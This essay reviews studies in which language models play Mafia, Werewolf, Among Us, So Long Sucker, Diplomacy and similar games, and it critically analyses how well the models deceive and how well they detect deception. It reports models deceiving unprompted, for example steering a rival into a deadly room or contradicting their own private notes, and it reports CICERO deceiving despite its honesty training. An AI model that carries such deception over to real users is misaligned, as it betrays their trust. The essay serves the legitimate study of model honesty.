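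GPT-4o's faithful agents voted for a traitor only 10% of the time. At the first vote, three of the eight players each could choose were traitors, so a random guess would have been right 37.5% of the time. The rules alone can't explain a result so far below chance. Something in the discussions probably led these agents to vote for the wrong players, though ten games is a small sample.

Curvo suggests that skill at deceiving may grow faster than skill at detecting deception. The experiment can't separate the two skills because GPT-4o played both sides. When traitors survive, it could be because GPT-4o deceives well or because it detects deception poorly. Groups that mixed different models could separate these explanations.

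*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf with two wolves, four villagers, a seer (the detective) and a doctor who can protect one player each night. The wolves won 70% of the games, the villagers won 10%, and 20% ended without a winner. If votes were random and the seer and doctor had no powers, the wolves would win about 77%. Those powers should lower the figure, but the voting rule should raise it, because removing a player required a majority and a day without a removal does the wolves no harm. The 70% win rate is therefore weak evidence that lying helped the wolves win.

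### A liar, a witness and a judge

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single conversation. This version has one killer, one detective and two villagers. On the first night, the killer always removes a villager and the detective always learns who the killer is. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote. The detective and the killer have every reason to vote against each other, so the remaining villager usually decides the game.

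Ten models played 14,000 games, and the killer won 35.4% of them. When the detective made an accusation, killers almost always accused the detective in return. A villager who chose between the two at random would have let the killer win half the time.

A killer who confessed would almost certainly lose, so lying raises the killer's chance of winning by about 35 percentage points over honesty, whether the killer alone is honest or every player is. But the killer would do better still if nobody could speak. The killer wouldn't know which of the other two players was the detective, and if the killer and the villager both guessed, the killer would win 5/12 of games, or about 42%. Talk therefore reduced the killer's chances by about six points, because it let the detective tell the villager the truth.

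Costa and Vicente summarize the results with a formula for p, the killer's chance of winning:

log[p/(1 − p)] = v × (m − d)

Here m measures how well the killer deceives, d how well the detective reveals the truth, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If v is 1 and d exceeds m by 0.6, the killer has a 35% chance. Doubling v cuts that to 23%. But if m exceeds d by 0.6, doubling v raises the killer's chance from 65% to 77%. A more responsive listener helps whichever side argues better, even if that side is lying.

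The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to four fifths of the combinations of models and predicting the rest. Its error was 76.6% lower than if it had always predicted 50%. Its largest errors came when it predicted that the killer would usually win, so it is less reliable for very successful liars.

How often the killer won depended more on its opponents than on which model played the killer. The table gives averages calculated from the published win counts. Each of the ten models played the killer in 100 games against each pair of opponents.

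| Model playing both detective and villager | Killer's average win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 9% |

Against the same opponents, the best killer, DeepSeek V3.1, won an average of 40% of games and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, won 20%. Killers also won some games more because the detective stayed silent than because they lied. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round of talk in 99.8% of games, whereas Llama 3.1 8B never revealed it in 69.9%.

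Small changes to the setting also affected the results. Killers won 41% of games in which they spoke last. When the researchers replaced their instructions of about 800 words with 12 words, the new deception scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the old ones, so the ranking of liars is a rough guide.

### How well do the models spot lies?

The models differed widely in how well they played villagers in Costa and Vicente's game. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the same as tossing a coin. Larger models weren't reliably better. All of these models have stronger successors, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

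After each statement in Agarwal and colleagues' study, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The judgments matched the speaker's label 52% of the time according to the paper, or 57% according to the counts in its table. In those counts, speakers labeled 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so an observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right more often than the models were.

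Suspicion often fell on the wrong players. Average suspicion was 53% for wolves, 55% for the seer and 61% for the doctor. Both the seer and the doctor have good reason to hide what they know, because the wolves would kill them if they revealed it too early. Suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, but a wolf needs to survive only a few votes.

Models playing as wolves in Werewolf leave traces of their role in their language. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers did. Five language models acting as judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time on a shared set of statements.

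These traces don't necessarily come from lying. Cui and colleagues held the public conversation constant and told six models that they were wolves, but gave them a villager's goal when they spoke. The models' language still became more certain and more emotionally intense. So a model that knows it is a wolf may talk differently even when it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The researchers also didn't check whether any statement was true, so a judge who identifies a wolf hasn't necessarily caught a lie.

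### Do the players who lie more win more?

A high rate of lying doesn't necessarily give the killers an advantage. In *WOLF*, wolves labeled 76% of their own statements deceptive (56 of 74), but villagers labeled 71% of theirs deceptive too (107 of 150). The paper's summary gives a much lower figure for wolves, 31% of turns, which is hard to reconcile with the 76%. Many of the villagers' "deceptions" were hedges or cautious omissions, and asking players to rate their own honesty after every statement may have encouraged them to overreport deception.

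*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) tests for a direct link between lying and winning in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. All players were copies of Llama 3.2, an older model from Meta. Each game had four to eight players, and the number of impostors varied. Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive statements into types.

Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, and outright falsehood made up only 2.2%. Impostors won more often than the crew, and each extra impostor sharply increased their advantage. But the amount of falsehood, concealment or equivocation in a game didn't reliably predict who won.

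Milkowski and Weninger conclude that these agents use deception mainly as a defense, because equivocation rose with the number of players the group ejected. A simpler explanation may be that games with more ejections usually have more meetings, which give agents more chances to be vague. The classifier also found equivocation among crewmates, who had no role to hide, so some of it may be the model's ordinary way of speaking.

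The lack of a link between lying and winning is also hard to interpret. Impostors in trouble may lie more, which would make lying look useless even if each lie improved their chances. And if nearly all impostors equivocate all the time, the data contain few honest impostors for comparison.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) let the players choose whether to deceive. Five models at a time played a series of three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chose to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earned points by helping the mission and exposing saboteurs. Defectors earned a bonus if they sabotaged the mission and a majority of cooperators didn't accuse them. The researchers presented the same game in ten settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest. Twelve models played over 1,000 games.

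Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and ranked first overall, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 20% of the time and ranked second to last. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between cooperation rate and overall rating is about 0.8, so the models that chose to deceive least generally did best.

Defecting was not necessarily a mistake. Claude was also the most successful defector, winning nearly half of the games in which it took that role. More capable models may play both roles better and also prefer to cooperate. Claude may also have defected only when its chances were good, so we can't infer from its success as a defector what it would have earned by defecting every time.

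The defectors rarely needed false statements. A model sorted their successful deceptive messages by type, and outright falsehoods made up at most 9% for any player and none for most players. Most of the other messages steered the discussion or shifted blame. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that they had altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often. Overall, the altered models used more direct falsehood and omission but were worse at achieving their goals. Clumsier lying may explain their poor results, but the alteration may also have damaged other abilities.

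### Changing the lying but not the role

None of these win rates isolates the effect of lying. Werewolves and villagers differ in their knowledge, goals and night actions, as well as in how often they lie. In Costa and Vicente's game, the role stays fixed while the model changes, but almost every killer lies, so few honest killers are available for comparison. A better test would compare honest and deceptive players in the same role.

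*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. One agent knows which room is deadly, and in the basic version the others don't know that anyone has this information. An agent gets 2 points for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, 0 if three or more share it, and −1 for entering the deadly room. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then make their final choices.

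If the informed agent tells the truth and the others believe it, four agents must share three food rooms. At best, two get 2 points each and two get 1, an average of 1.5. If the informed agent instead lies and sends one rival to the deadly room, the remaining three can each have a food room alone and get 2 points. Compared with that average, the informed agent gains half a point and its victim loses 2.5. But the informed agent can also get 2 points honestly, by warning everyone and persuading them to leave it a food room of its own.

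Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times against the same mix of opponents, without being told to deceive. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Some of this deception was silence, which the researchers count as deceptive when it withholds information others need. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put another agent in the deadly room. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent.

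When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how models respond when others have reason to suspect them. The informed agents may have expected lies to fail, or they may have taken the announcement as a hint to share what they knew.

Suspicion harmed some of the other agents. In the basic version, agents that challenged an honest warning entered the deadly room twice as often as those that didn't. They couldn't check the warning, and an agent that disbelieved it could easily choose the deadly room.

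The researchers also made a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in two ways. Adding an "honesty" direction to its internal activity cut deception to 0%, and training it to stay honest under adversarial pressure cut it to 6%. Methods like these isolate the effect of deception much better than comparing wolves with villagers, because the model has the same information and possible payoffs each time. Researchers still need to check that the change hasn't made the model better or worse at the rest of the game.

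*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* reports that permission to lie raised the share of dishonest declarations from 44% to 65% among agents that announced their next moves. Most of the increase came from declarations in which an agent named one target and then attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of all declarations. Promises of peace followed by an attack remained rare, at 2% or less. Lying can therefore become much more common without any increase in the kind of lie that most directly exploits trust.

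### A game that requires betrayal

So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, is a four-player game with no hidden killers. Players place colored chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips must persuade others to give them some or leave the game. Players need allies to survive, but only the last remaining player wins, so every alliance must eventually end.

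*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (January 2026) covers 162 games played by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. When each player had three chips, GPT-OSS won 67% of games and Gemini won 9%. With seven chips each, games lasted about three times as long, and Gemini won 90% while GPT-OSS won 10%.

Gemini sometimes offered to hold allies' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, then declared the bank closed. In 16 of the 162 games, all four players were copies of Gemini, and the bank never appeared. The copies instead talked about taking turns capturing piles, mentioning "rotation" 377 times. Each won about a quarter of those games. According to the write-up, Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weaker ones.

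The even win rates don't support that conclusion. Each game has exactly one winner, so four equally skilled players will each win about a quarter of the games whether they all cooperate or all cheat. For the same reason, such a group can't win more games by deceiving one another than by all being honest. The talk of rotation is better evidence that Gemini behaved differently with its copies, but every game still had three losers. The copies may also have repeated the word because copies of one model easily adopt one another's suggestions.

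The figures for manipulation are weak too. The 237 "gaslighting phrases" in the write-up are all uses of four expressions: "Look at the board", "Obviously", "As promised" and "You're hallucinating". A player could use any of these honestly. One reader who tried the game reported on the forum page for *So Long Sucker* that Kimi kept inventing facts about who held which chips, and the experimenter agreed that Kimi struggled to keep track. "You're hallucinating" may therefore sometimes have been accurate. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared 23 times in the 146 games against other models, so most of those games can't have included it.

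Gemini may also have won because its opponents were weak. Kimi and Qwen won none of the long games. A model that keeps track of the chips over 54 turns has a large advantage over models that lose track, even if it never lies. Readers in the same discussion proposed a tournament with stronger models, but the experimenter couldn't afford one.

Another commenter on *So Long Sucker* questioned whether a game that requires betrayal also requires deception. A player could offer an ally a deal while openly saying that a betrayal might come later. Both might accept, because an alliance that will probably end is still better than none. The commenter also suggested that skilled players might learn to keep their word early and believe nobody near the end. If so, the frequent lies in this experiment would reflect the players' inexperience more than the rules.

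The private notes provide some evidence of real deception. In 107 cases, a model's notes contradicted what it said in public, such as when it planned to eliminate a player while offering that player an alliance. But the players sent 4,768 messages, and GPT-OSS never wrote any private notes, so the count can't show how often each model lied or whether games with more lies had different winners.

### Diplomacy

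The board game Diplomacy allows more lasting alliances. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They can break their promises, and a player who wants to win outright must usually turn on an ally.

CICERO, a program from Meta, reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022. As Casey and colleagues recount, its developers had trained it to be honest, but later research found that it deceived other players anyway. Its success doesn't show how much the deception helped, because CICERO combined conversation with strong planning of its moves. A good tactician can win without lying, and may also find more chances to gain by attacking an ally. Liars would then finish higher even if what they said had no effect.

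Counting lies may also be a poor way to measure whether lying helps a player win. Many broken promises are exposed as soon as orders are revealed, and a lie over something small can make a player's neighbors wary for the rest of the game. A player who lies every turn soon has no allies left to deceive. One lie might be enough to win if the player stays honest until the stakes are high, as the enemy does in Sobel's theory of credibility.
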